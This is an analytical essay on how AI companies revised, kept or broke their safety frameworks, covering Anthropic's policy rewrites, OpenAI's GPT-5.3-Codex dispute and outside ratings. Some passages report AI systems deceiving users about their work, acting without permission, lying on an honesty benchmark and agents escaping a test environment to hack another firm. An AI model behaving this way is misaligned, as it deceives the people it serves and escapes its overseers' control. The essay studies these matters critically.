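| Escape clause | Only in an "extreme emergency" (2023) | If a rival passes a threshold without "equivalent" safeguards (October 2024) | Not listed in the changelog |
| Defining the next safety level | "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3" (2023) | A promise to reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level (March 2025) | In the changelog, but not in the summary on its website |
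| Security against insiders | Excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Excludes all "sophisticated insiders" and all state-compromised ones (14 May 2025) | In both; the website summary calls it "a minor revision" |
| Pausing | "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without safeguards (May 2025) | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", of its recommendations for the industry (February 2026) | In a long announcement |

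In the first version of its safety framework, Anthropic promised to plan safety measures one level ahead, because it expected measures written for more distant levels to become outdated. It therefore had to work out what level 4 required before it had a level 3 model to sell. In March 2025 it dropped the promise because, in its view, dangerous capabilities do not come in neat levels and the rule added complexity. The change is partly a correction, since the October 2024 revision had already separated thresholds from levels, but it also weakens the commitment, because Anthropic can now reach one set of safeguards without having planned the next.

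Anthropic revised its policy on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 safeguards. Those safeguards include security against theft of the model's weights, but the revised standard no longer covers a large group of potential thieves, the employees with access to the systems that process the weights. The policy classes these employees as sophisticated. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was many users getting round the model's restrictions, which doesn't require stealing the weights, and that few employees could carry out a theft anyway. Outsiders can't check the second claim without knowing how many people have that access. Criminals could also take over an honest employee's account.

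The timing suggests that Anthropic's security met the new standard but not the old one, though the company may have had temporary measures that satisfied both. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky's personal account of the February 2026 rewrite, complicates this suspicion. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the policy, recalls that some people had thought the company was aiming to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others had understood the standard to be lower. He considers the more demanding aim unrealistic in the time available. For the second group the revision was a clarification, but anyone outside the company who had taken the earlier text literally lost a protection.

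### The report of "quiet backpedalling"

On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had put a model under level 3 safeguards without keeping its 2023 promise to define level 4 first. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. But according to Anthropic's changelog, the company dropped the promise in March 2025.

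The newsletter Obsolete added a correction about how Anthropic had recorded a change to its safety policy. The main list of versions on Anthropic's website did not mention the change, but a comparison document linked from the same page did. Anthropic also told Obsolete that its current policy did define capability thresholds for level 4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had been more specific, because it also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was approaching those thresholds.

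Both sides are partly right about the substance. Anthropic had published level 4 thresholds and tested Claude Opus 4 against them before release. But a level also includes safeguards, and in February 2026 Anthropic described its higher levels as "largely undefined".

Anthropic described the March revision on its website as "minor updates clarifying" which thresholds would require stronger safeguards. It mentioned the new promise to reconsider thresholds but not the old promise that this replaced. The charge that Anthropic made the change "quietly" is fair in the sense that the company left it out of the summary most visitors would read, but it would be unfair to say that Anthropic hid the change, since anyone who opened the linked document could find it.

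Obsolete asked what a commitment means if a company can retract it without public scrutiny. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed that the company could change the policy at any time, saying that changes require board approval in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That procedure can stop a chief executive from rewriting the policy alone, but it doesn't alert outsiders when the board approves a change.

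### Why Anthropic dropped the pause commitment

Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its models below an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, of 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with risk reports and a roadmap of goals.

In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests could not settle whether a model was dangerous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. Third, some of the safeguards it expected to need might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a RAND report which found that security able to withstand the most capable states is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely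 enough to meet easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year. He thinks the old policy worked when its goals were hard but achievable. It led people across the company to build defences against jailbreaks that he believes Anthropic would not otherwise have built. But Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to build the security they required in that time without something close to a pause, perhaps lasting years.

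He also thinks a pause would have failed as a warning. Anthropic had switched on its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 because it couldn't show that the risk was low. Nine months and a large trial later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If it had stopped work on that basis, he expects most people would have accused it of crying wolf and at least some competitors would have treated the pause as an opportunity.

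Karnofsky's last argument concerns the company's honesty with itself. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to slow down or stop if it declared that a model had passed one of the next thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls, but it was coming close to difficult ones. By 10 February, Anthropic had found it increasingly hard to rule out one of its thresholds for automated research. Two weeks later, the rewrite removed that threshold and the duty to make a detailed case about the risks of a model that passed it, though Anthropic discusses some of the same risks in its new reports.

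Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause when the time came, or dropped it openly, and they preferred the last. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they noted that it had not lowered any safeguard already in place. But they thought the rewrite made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would attract far more criticism than admitting high risk in a published report. They also worried that other companies would weaken their frameworks without adding anything in return.

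They also say Anthropic's default has changed. It used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker ones and adds to them only in certain circumstances.

Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, takes a harsher view in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She attributes the rewrite to companies writing their own rules and judging their own performance under commercial pressure. She quotes a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". She and Karnofsky agree on most of the facts, but he treats the burden of the old promise as a sign of bad design. She thinks the promise failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, and wants rules that bind every developer.

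Karnofsky's defence of the rewrite raises doubts about the earlier policy. He writes that such a policy will not make any leading company pause alone for long, and that a company would probably abandon a promise made only to look good once it clearly mattered. If that was true in 2023, people who relied on Anthropic's promise thought it constrained the company more than it did, which is safety-washing even if nobody intended it. He accepts that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause alone, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

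He still calls the old commitment to pause unilaterally "implied", which understates what the company said. In its submission for the Bletchley summit, Anthropic singled out the pause and described the policy as protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting". In remarks for the same summit, it advised companies to make clear internally that missing a safety deadline "directly impacts" their ability to continue training models. These statements gave people good reason to expect Anthropic to pause under ordinary competition, although a careful reader could have found the emergency exception.

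The pressure Karnofsky describes also suggests that the promise had some force. If everyone inside Anthropic had expected to ignore it, nobody would have worried much about declaring that a model had passed a threshold. The company might still not have paused, but dropping the promise seems to have changed more than appearances. It may have helped by making the company's risk assessments more honest, done harm by removing a reason to hold a model back, or both.

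Anthropic could instead have waited and used the escape clause. METR's original proposal required a company that did so to tell its employees, board and government openly that its scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky preferred to revise early because he expected such a declaration to cause little alarm and to teach other developers that they could scrap commitments as soon as those commitments became inconvenient. Critics can reply that revising early taught a similar lesson and let Anthropic avoid making the declaration.

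### Smaller changes since the rewrite

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. One change in April was a true clarification, stating that the company remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) describes that month's changes as "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledges "some substantive changes" to the threshold for automated AI research.

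Anthropic changed that threshold again in July, in a way that few people would notice without working through an example. Suppose AI capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year without much help from AI. That rate would now be 6, but with AI doing much of the research, actual progress is 12. Under the April wording, Anthropic compared actual progress with what it would expect without much help from AI, so 12 could meet the threshold because it is double 6. In July it added a second comparison, with the fastest sustained progress it had observed without such help. That was 10 in this example, so progress would now have to reach 20.

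Anthropic explained that it wanted the threshold to catch the start of runaway improvement, and that AI which only offsets a slowdown might not cause it. This is a reasonable account of the threshold's purpose, but the change also means that some models would trigger the stronger measures later.

The July revision also loosened one transparency rule and added another. In February, Anthropic had promised to share its unredacted risk reports with all staff who have regular security clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, because some of the information is highly sensitive and the company is growing. It also now requires itself to disclose when it has redacted a public report.

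In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old version covered models that could significantly help a moderately resourced team cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The new one covers harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but only if the model can stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit. The revision can therefore loosen the threshold for some models and tighten it for others.

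### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's April 2025 revision made two changes that could reduce what the company had to do. It added the competitor clause, and it removed persuasion (a model's ability to change what people believe or do) from the risk categories the framework tracks.

OpenAI's competitor clause came six months after Anthropic widened its own escape clause, but OpenAI attached clearer conditions. After OpenAI changed how the Preparedness Framework treats persuasion, it could still restrict manipulation through its other rules. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 covers the subject again, though mainly through monitoring after release. Someone tracking only the Preparedness Framework would have recorded the loss of coverage in 2025 and missed its partial return a year later.

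Google DeepMind has moved the other way on harmful manipulation, which its framework listed among its risks by December 2025. In April 2026 it added a new type of threshold to its existing ones. A new threshold strengthens a framework only if the company must act when a model reaches it, so the number of thresholds is a poor measure of strictness.

Meta's framework also has a rule for changing it, but the rule alone doesn't show whether Meta's revisions have tightened or loosened its promises.

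### Testing the attention gap

The attention gap is the difference between how much notice a commitment gets when a company announces it and how much it gets when the company later weakens it. A good test would be to count articles about the commitment in a fixed set of news outlets in the week after its launch and again in the week after its weakening. Both counts would have to use the same search terms and include each syndicated story only once.

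The table applies a rougher version to two launches and three revisions at Anthropic. It compares the company's notice with outside reports identified from the following seven days. These are examples, not a full count, so "none identified" doesn't mean that nobody wrote anything.

| Event | Anthropic's own notice | Reports identified within seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of the policy, 19 September 2023 | Separate announcement | Not counted |
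| Launch of level 3 safeguards, 22 May 2025 | Separate announcement | *TIME*, the same day |
| Promise to define the next level dropped, 31 March 2025 | About 115 words, without naming the change | None identified; Obsolete reported it after 52 days |
| Security standard narrowed, 14 May 2025 | 45 words, naming the change | None identified; an online critic objected after nine days |
| Pause commitment dropped, 24 February 2026 | About 2,000 words | Semafor and Transformer |

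The launch and the weakening in May 2025 make the best comparison because they concern the same safeguards and happened eight days apart. According to Obsolete, *TIME* covered the launch and quoted Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan. The weakening got three sentences on a web page. This difference is consistent with an attention gap, though a change to a footnote about insiders is also less newsworthy than a model that might help a novice build a biological weapon.

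Version 3.0 is evidence against the simple claim that companies weaken their promises quietly. Anthropic published a long explanation the day it was released, and Karnofsky published a longer one. Kaplan told *TIME* that Anthropic could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". By the end of February, Semafor had reported that Anthropic was easing its restrictions, and Transformer, an AI policy publication, had run a piece called "The end of voluntary pauses".

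The policy's original launch may have received less coverage than the later decision to drop its pause commitment. Anthropic (2023) introduced the policy when the company was much smaller and little known outside AI. Without a count of coverage from the launch week, though, nobody can say which attracted more attention.

A company can publicize a change without saying exactly what it has removed. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 explains its reasons at length but never uses the word "pause". Readers learn that the company is adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments" but have to work out which earlier commitment it dropped. Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity, said the biggest change in the new version was the move away from implied promises to pause unilaterally.

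Press coverage also doesn't show what customers or recruits know. A hospital manager who read about the pause commitment in 2023 may have missed the news in February 2026, and she won't learn of the change from a sales page that mentions the policy by name. A survey could ask buyers and job applicants whether Anthropic has promised to stop if its safeguards fall behind. If many said yes, the coverage would not have corrected their outdated belief.

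### How outsiders find changes

The Midas Project records changes to companies' safety policies, and apparent violations of them, on a public site called Watchtower. Gallagher distinguishes companies that change their rules from those that evade or ignore them.

Anyone can detect a change in wording by saving a dated copy of a framework and using software to mark every deletion and insertion in the next version. They can then compare this redline with the company's changelog, and any deletion missing from the changelog deserves a closer look. To see whether the company's duties have changed, somebody has to apply both versions to the same cases, as in the example of the 12-point year.

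As of 26 May 2026, Anthropic's updates page offers every earlier version of its safety framework and provides redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It has none for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, the versions in which Anthropic widened the escape clause, dropped the promise to define the next level and dropped the pause commitment. The changelog entry for 3.0 describes it only as a comprehensive rewrite and links to the announcement. By comparing the texts, Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 had also removed radiological and nuclear risks without explanation.

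A redline of a complete rewrite would mark almost all of the text as changed, so Anthropic had some reason not to publish one. A list showing what happened to each old promise would be more useful. Larch's developer could number the 30 promises in its framework and state whether the new version keeps, moves, softens or drops each one. A customer could read the dropped promises in a minute, and the developer would find it hard to describe dropping any of them as a clarification.

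Comparing versions of a framework doesn't reveal every change in a company's commitments. Software can highlight the word "sophisticated" in a security standard, but it can't show how many employees the word covers. A company can also change how it interprets a sentence without changing the wording. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an early reaction to the October 2024 revision, anticipated this problem. It accepted that exact safeguards are hard to specify in advance, but pointed out that vaguer safeguards make the procedure for judging them "super important", and that the procedure amounted to little more than a decision by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. If those two people started to accept weaker evidence, a comparison of the texts would not show it.

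## What companies did when their frameworks became costly

Outsiders have to judge from a company's actions whether it has started to accept weaker evidence or reinterpreted one of its rules for convenience. They can learn little from most of those actions, because a company that means to follow its framework and one that wrote it for show act differently only when keeping a promise would delay a launch, make a product worse or lose a sale.

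A case is therefore useful only if the company made a definite promise and had something real to lose by keeping it. Several of the best-known cases meet only one of these conditions.

### Launches that came before the documents

In March 2025 Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its flagship, without a model card (Google's name for a system card). Obsolete reports that Google took weeks to publish a safety report and that its first attempt, in April, gave few details. Google had agreed with the White House in 2023 to report publicly on the abilities, limits and safety testing of its most powerful models. Google called the March release experimental, though the public could already use it. Google published late, but it may have finished its tests on time.

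OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. If that was right, OpenAI may not have broken any promise, but OpenAI itself decided which of its models counted as frontier.

Neither document would have taken much work to write. A company that skips a report to save a few weeks of staff time might still refuse to skip a safeguard when the danger is serious. But the omissions suggest that both companies expected to lose very little by not publishing a report.

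xAI missed a more definite promise, the Seoul deadline of February 2025 for publishing a framework. According to Gallagher, what xAI published that month was a draft made up largely of placeholders, and the fuller version came in August, six months late. xAI launched Grok 4 in July, between the two. It could hardly have broken its framework by doing so, because it didn't yet have a finished one.

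In its August framework, xAI made an unusually clear commitment not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher answers that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with models that act on their own, as coding models increasingly do. By her account, the rule had no exception for coding models, which makes this the clearest breach among the critics' cases. Outsiders could detect it because xAI had committed to a specific number.

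xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but presumably means the share of lies, since that is what the limit covers.) xAI may have worked to get under the limit or may have been lucky, and a single score can't show which.

Google's update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, is harder to judge. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 the updated mode scored 84.6% on an abstract reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project, Gallagher's organisation, asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that that model's evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further safety tests before launch.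 A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and the Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model.

If the inference is right, Google's first answer was misleading. Google could still have kept its promise, because it could have tested the model without publishing the results. Users would have gone a week without them, and nobody outside Google can say whether the private tests were as thorough as the ones it publishes.

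### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, when it was trying to win back its lead in AI coding. It was the first model the company had treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI explains in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the preset thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests.

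The High rating led OpenAI to do real work on misuse. The company built an automated monitor to read prompts and answers, sent some risky requests to a weaker model, and required frequent users of the riskiest functions to verify their identity. This made the product worse for some honest customers. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only 37% of the user prompts the monitor flagged belonged in the restricted categories.

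The safeguards had known weaknesses at launch. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks (single techniques that work on many different requests) and found six complete ones against the monitor. The UK AI Security Institute built another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided not to delay the release over the testers' jailbreaks, partly because someone who got past the monitor could still lose their account. It promised to fix those jailbreaks afterwards.

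The Midas Project's complaint concerned a different danger, that the model itself might deceive OpenAI or sabotage its research. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports the group's claim that a High cybersecurity rating also required safeguards against this, and that OpenAI released the model without them. OpenAI admits in the system card that it monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and says such monitoring would not be adequate for a "Safeguards Report", the document that sets out its protections.

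OpenAI replied that it had followed the framework. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). OpenAI's tests and its internal advisory group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode answered that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Mowshowitz and the AI safety writer Steven Adler reached the same view, according to Gallagher.

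OpenAI's reply is weak because it concedes that the old wording could suggest that any High rating in cybersecurity required the safeguards, and because OpenAI announced the narrower reading in the system card, on the day it released the model. Anyone who had read the framework in January would have expected more protection than OpenAI thought it required. This kind of shortfall amounts to safety-washing, whether or not OpenAI had always meant the narrower rule.

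The evidence on autonomy was also thin. OpenAI says it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Elsewhere in the same card, it says the model's hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". American government testers saw the model continue to make progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours, but the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a suite of long, multi-stage attacks.

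OpenAI responded to its two uncertainties in opposite ways. It applied the misuse safeguards because it couldn't rule out dangerous hacking ability. It couldn't reliably measure autonomy either, but in that case it relied on the substitute tests and didn't apply the other safeguards. The misuse safeguards were ready after months of work, while the internal monitoring was not. OpenAI may have interpreted the framework to fit the launch date, or it may have honestly believed that misuse was the more urgent danger.

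The claim matters legally because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and forbids misleading statements about compliance. In February the attorney general's office declined to say whether it was investigating, and no official finding on this release has become public. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation can't do much to deter a company that fears losing a market. Gallagher compares it with OpenAI's valuation at the time, $730 billion.

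In September, the Midas Project also alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sorts this risk and three others into tiers. The Romanian outlet Capital, in *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, lists the releases as the preview and full versions of GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI denied breaking the law and pointed to its system cards and its older Preparedness Framework, under which it had assessed the models. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, so assessments made under it would not replace the missing one.

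California sued OpenAI on 16 November over a separate incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state is suing under public nuisance and unfair competition law and seeks $2,500 per violation. The attorney general also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson responds that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Even if California wins, the judgment may not settle whether OpenAI broke its framework in February.

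### What made companies hold back

Companies have also held back for safety reasons, to their own disadvantage, though in each case they might have done the same without a framework. Anthropic, for instance, refused the Pentagon's terms because of its usage policy, not its safety framework. The next table lists five examples of restraint that the companies' critics mention less often.

| Restraint | What came before it | Did the framework call for it? |
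|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards (May 2025) | Tests that could not rule out serious help with biological weapons | Yes |
| OpenAI halts some internal work on GPT-6 Astra (early August 2026) | Signs that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity; the July breach | Yes, if Astra was Critical |
| OpenAI pauses some frontier training (August 2026) | The July breach; the same signs about Astra | Partly |
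| OpenAI limits access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities (September 2026) | The Critical rating | Yes, as one way of providing safeguards |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Tests that found deception and unauthorised actions | Not clearly |

The strongest case for the framework is Claude Opus 4. Anthropic added classifiers and security for the model even though it had suffered no public disaster that month. It called the step "precautionary and provisional" and said it could return the model to the lower level if further tests were reassuring. A company without a framework might have waited for proof of danger before paying for these measures.

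Fear of being blamed for a biological attack could have had the same effect. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) say in *International AI Safety Report* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out help with biological weapons. OpenAI first did so with ChatGPT agent in July, about two months after Anthropic, which could not be sure that OpenAI would follow. All three companies had frameworks, so there is no leading company without one to compare them with. Anthropic also released the model on the day it announced the safeguards. The episode therefore shows that the framework could make Anthropic spend money and inconvenience users, but not that it could make Anthropic delay a release. Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard eight days earlier, which weakens even the evidence about spending.

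OpenAI's restraint over Astra had more than one cause. Reuters reported that in early August the company said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls. The pause closely fits the framework, whose safeguards for a Critical model also apply during development. In a statement about Astra that month, OpenAI said the framework "has already guided us through other capability transitions" and that it was applying the same principle again.

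The wider training pause is less clear. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives two reasons for it, the Hugging Face incident and, "separately", the early evidence about Astra. The company stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models meant for release for two weeks, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Any company whose agents had just broken into another firm's servers would have had reason to stop and check its controls, even if only because its lawyers advised it. A government may also have pressed OpenAI privately, and outsiders would not necessarily know.

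Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the pause to strengthen isolation, monitoring and alignment controls. Better isolation addresses the problem from July, when agents escaped from tests. The framework may have supplied the vocabulary and a ready procedure, but the July incident alone could explain most of the pause.

The limits on Astra's release are better evidence for the framework, because they address misuse by customers and match the Critical rating that OpenAI gave the model on 1 September. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would stop some businesses and agencies from using Astra to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, but it still released the model. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had "ever broadly deployed". Selected organisations got it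 first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

The framework allows a quick release, since OpenAI can sell a model rated Critical, the highest rating, once the safeguards are good enough. But OpenAI itself judged them good enough, two days after announcing the rating. To tell how much the rating constrained the company, an outsider would need to know whether the safeguards delayed the launch or were ready by the date OpenAI had already chosen.

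GPT-6.1 Astra never reached customers. An OpenAI representative said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). *The Wall Street Journal*, quoted in the thezvi blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model was less truthful than its predecessor in telling users what it had done. According to the *Journal*, it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

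These safety problems are also product defects, since a business does not want an assistant that lies about its work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business. OpenAI did not say that the model had crossed a threshold in its framework. The company also gave up less than it seemed, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base. The decision did leave Anthropic's newest model without a new rival, which thezvi thought put Anthropic in a strong position.

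The framework could have helped indirectly. A company that routinely tests for dangerous behaviour will learn things about its models that it might otherwise miss, and its staff will be used to the idea that a bad result can stop a launch. But this benefit would not show that OpenAI would have held back a model that customers loved and that was dangerous only to other people.

### How sixteen companies did on their White House promises

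These episodes all come from four companies, and most became news because something had gone wrong or seemed about to. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead took eight promises that sixteen companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024 and looked for evidence on every one. The promises are broader than a safety framework and include watermarking and research on social risks, but they also cover testing for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights.

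The researchers split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. For each company, they searched its own public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave a point if the documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. A zero means that the team found no adequate public evidence, so a company that kept a promise in private could still score zero.

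The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Amazon and Meta scored 66.7% each, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.3%.

Companies did best where keeping a promise also helped them sell. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues note is something the market rewards. Only Anthropic showed that it had a programme for detecting insiders who might steal a model. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and no company on full marks it could not have been higher than 20.8%.)

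Secrecy explains part of this, since a company that describes its security in detail may help thieves. But it is a poor explanation for the low average score (34.4%) on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, because a reward works better when more people know about it.

The scoring was generous in other places. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Several companies got full marks for watermarking because they make no audio or image models. OpenAI's 83.3% therefore means that it had documented something adequate on 25 of the 30 indicators. The scores don't measure whether companies kept their promises when they became expensive, or whether the promises changed anything. A company that already ran a bug bounty in 2022 would get the same point as one that started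 a bounty because of its promise.

### Which cases outsiders get to see

Comparing the number of known breaches with the number of known acts of restraint would make companies' record look better than it is. Breaches can stay hidden inside a company, particularly if they involve a test that nobody ran or a warning that a manager ignored. Companies also have good reason to announce restraint, because it makes them look responsible.

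But much compliance is invisible too. If a team postpones a training run by three weeks because the framework requires another test, the company may tell nobody, since doing so would reveal its plans to competitors. Watchdogs look for broken promises, and journalists seldom report that a company kept one. Candid companies also give their critics more evidence. Critics used OpenAI's own admission about its internal monitoring in the case against GPT-5.3-Codex, and a company that had left it out of the system card might have escaped the accusation.

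A hypothetical example shows how badly the public record can mislead. Suppose two developers each face 20 occasions when following their frameworks is costly. The first keeps its promises 16 times and the second 8 times. Each announces 4 of the times it kept them, and outsiders discover 2 breaches at each. Their public records are identical, although the second developer broke its promises three times as often as the first.

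Outsiders can't correct for this without knowing how often a framework required a delay or a safeguard. Larch's developer could log each such occasion, what it did, and how much time or money that took. It could publish the totals once a year without naming unreleased models. Staff from an outside evaluator who already work inside the company could check that nobody had left out the embarrassing entries.

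## Whether ratings reward well-written or well-followed frameworks

Until companies publish logs of that kind, anyone who wants a quick comparison of their safety has to rely on outside ratings. Most raters can't observe the companies' internal practices either, so they score what the companies publish. A rating based mainly on published material is a document-based rating, and a company could in principle earn a good one by writing a strict framework and ignoring it.

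### How the main ratings work

GovAI's *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria for judging frameworks, each graded from A to F. It is meant to help governments, academics and civil society assess the frameworks, but does not grade any.

SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, published its first ratings in October 2024 (Chow (2024), *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*). It scored companies out of 5, and according to *Towards quantitative AI risk management*, none came close to the score above 4 that would count as "strong". By July 2025 SaferAI had moved to 65 criteria and a percentage scale (Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025)). It had also stopped counting system cards and research papers, partly because counting them favoured companies that publish a lot. Comparing its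 2024 and 2025 scores therefore can't show whether a company's framework improved.

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* applied the 65 criteria to twelve frameworks. It was written by SaferAI's researchers, including Siméon Campos, the critic of the name "responsible scaling". Each criterion has a checklist. One criterion is whether the framework states the most risk the company will accept, for example as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. A framework scores 0% if it never mentions the subject, 10% for a bare mention, 25% for a partial treatment, and so on up to 100%. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

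The criteria cover identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk, each worth a quarter of the total. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on these, and its overall score of 34% was the highest of the twelve companies. OpenAI followed with 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion would have scored 54%. The criteria come from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so low scores partly reflect how new AI risk management is. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which still contained the unconditional pause commitment.

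The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers much more than frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six domains. Five of the companies also answered its survey. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six results for an overall grade. Anthropic came first with a C+ overall and a B- for its safety framework.

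### What the Index measures

The Index is based only partly on documents. Its indicators fall roughly into three groups. The first is text, or what a company has written, signed or said, such as a framework or a public pledge. The second is disclosed practice, or what a company does, known mostly from its own account, such as whether it runs trials of how much its models help novices. The third is observed outcomes, or results that outsiders measured or reported, such as benchmark scores and safety incidents.

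| Domain | Text | Disclosed practice | Observed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Current harms | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential safety | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Information sharing | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **13** | **18** | **6** |

A few indicators could fit in another category. For example, the incident reporting indicator covers both a company's promises and its record, and is counted here as practice.

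Because the six domains count equally, the totals don't show how much each group affects the overall grade. If reviewers gave every indicator in a domain the same weight, text would account for about 42% of the grade, disclosed practice for 45% and observed outcomes for 13%. The institute says it can't verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", so a company that exaggerated its testing could improve its grade for practice as well as for text.

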